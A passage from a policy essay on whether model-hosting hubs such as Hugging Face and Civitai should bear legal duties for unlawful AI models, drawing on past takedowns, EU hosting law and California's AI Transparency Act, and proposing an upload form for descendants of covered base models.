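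Hubs sometimes remove models. In 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a version of the open model GPT-J that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an extremist discussion board. Copies remained available elsewhere. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models made to imitate real people. Users then re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. Removal made the models harder to find, but anyone who had saved a copy could upload it again.

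The case for giving hubs duties is mainly practical. A hub has an account for each uploader, even if it doesn't know the person's name, and it can act against a foreign publisher whom a European or Californian authority can't reach.

Heavy duties on hubs would have serious drawbacks, though. A hub that risked a large fine for each unsafe model would probably reject anything unusual, including the altered models that safety researchers need to share. Small hubs might close, and uploaders with something to hide would be the first to move to hubs in other countries or to file-sharing networks.

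Existing law suggests making model hubs responsible only for unlawful models they know about. In the EU, companies that host other people's content must let users report illegal material and risk liability if they knowingly leave it up, but they have no general duty to look for it. A model published without a required assessment is arguably illegal material. California's 2025 amendments to its AI Transparency Act take a similar approach. From January 2027, hosts must not knowingly offer image generators that fail to mark their output.

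A release mandate could combine a knowledge rule like these with a short form at upload. The hub could require the form only for descendants of the few base models the mandate covers, so most uploaders would never see it. If an uploader left the form blank, or if the answers conflicted with the ancestry software's results, the hub would hold the file until someone completed or corrected the form. This would catch careless publishers and make it riskier for a company to hide behind a subsidiary, because the company would have to put a false statement in writing. An anonymous uploader could still lie and, if the hub noticed, open another account.
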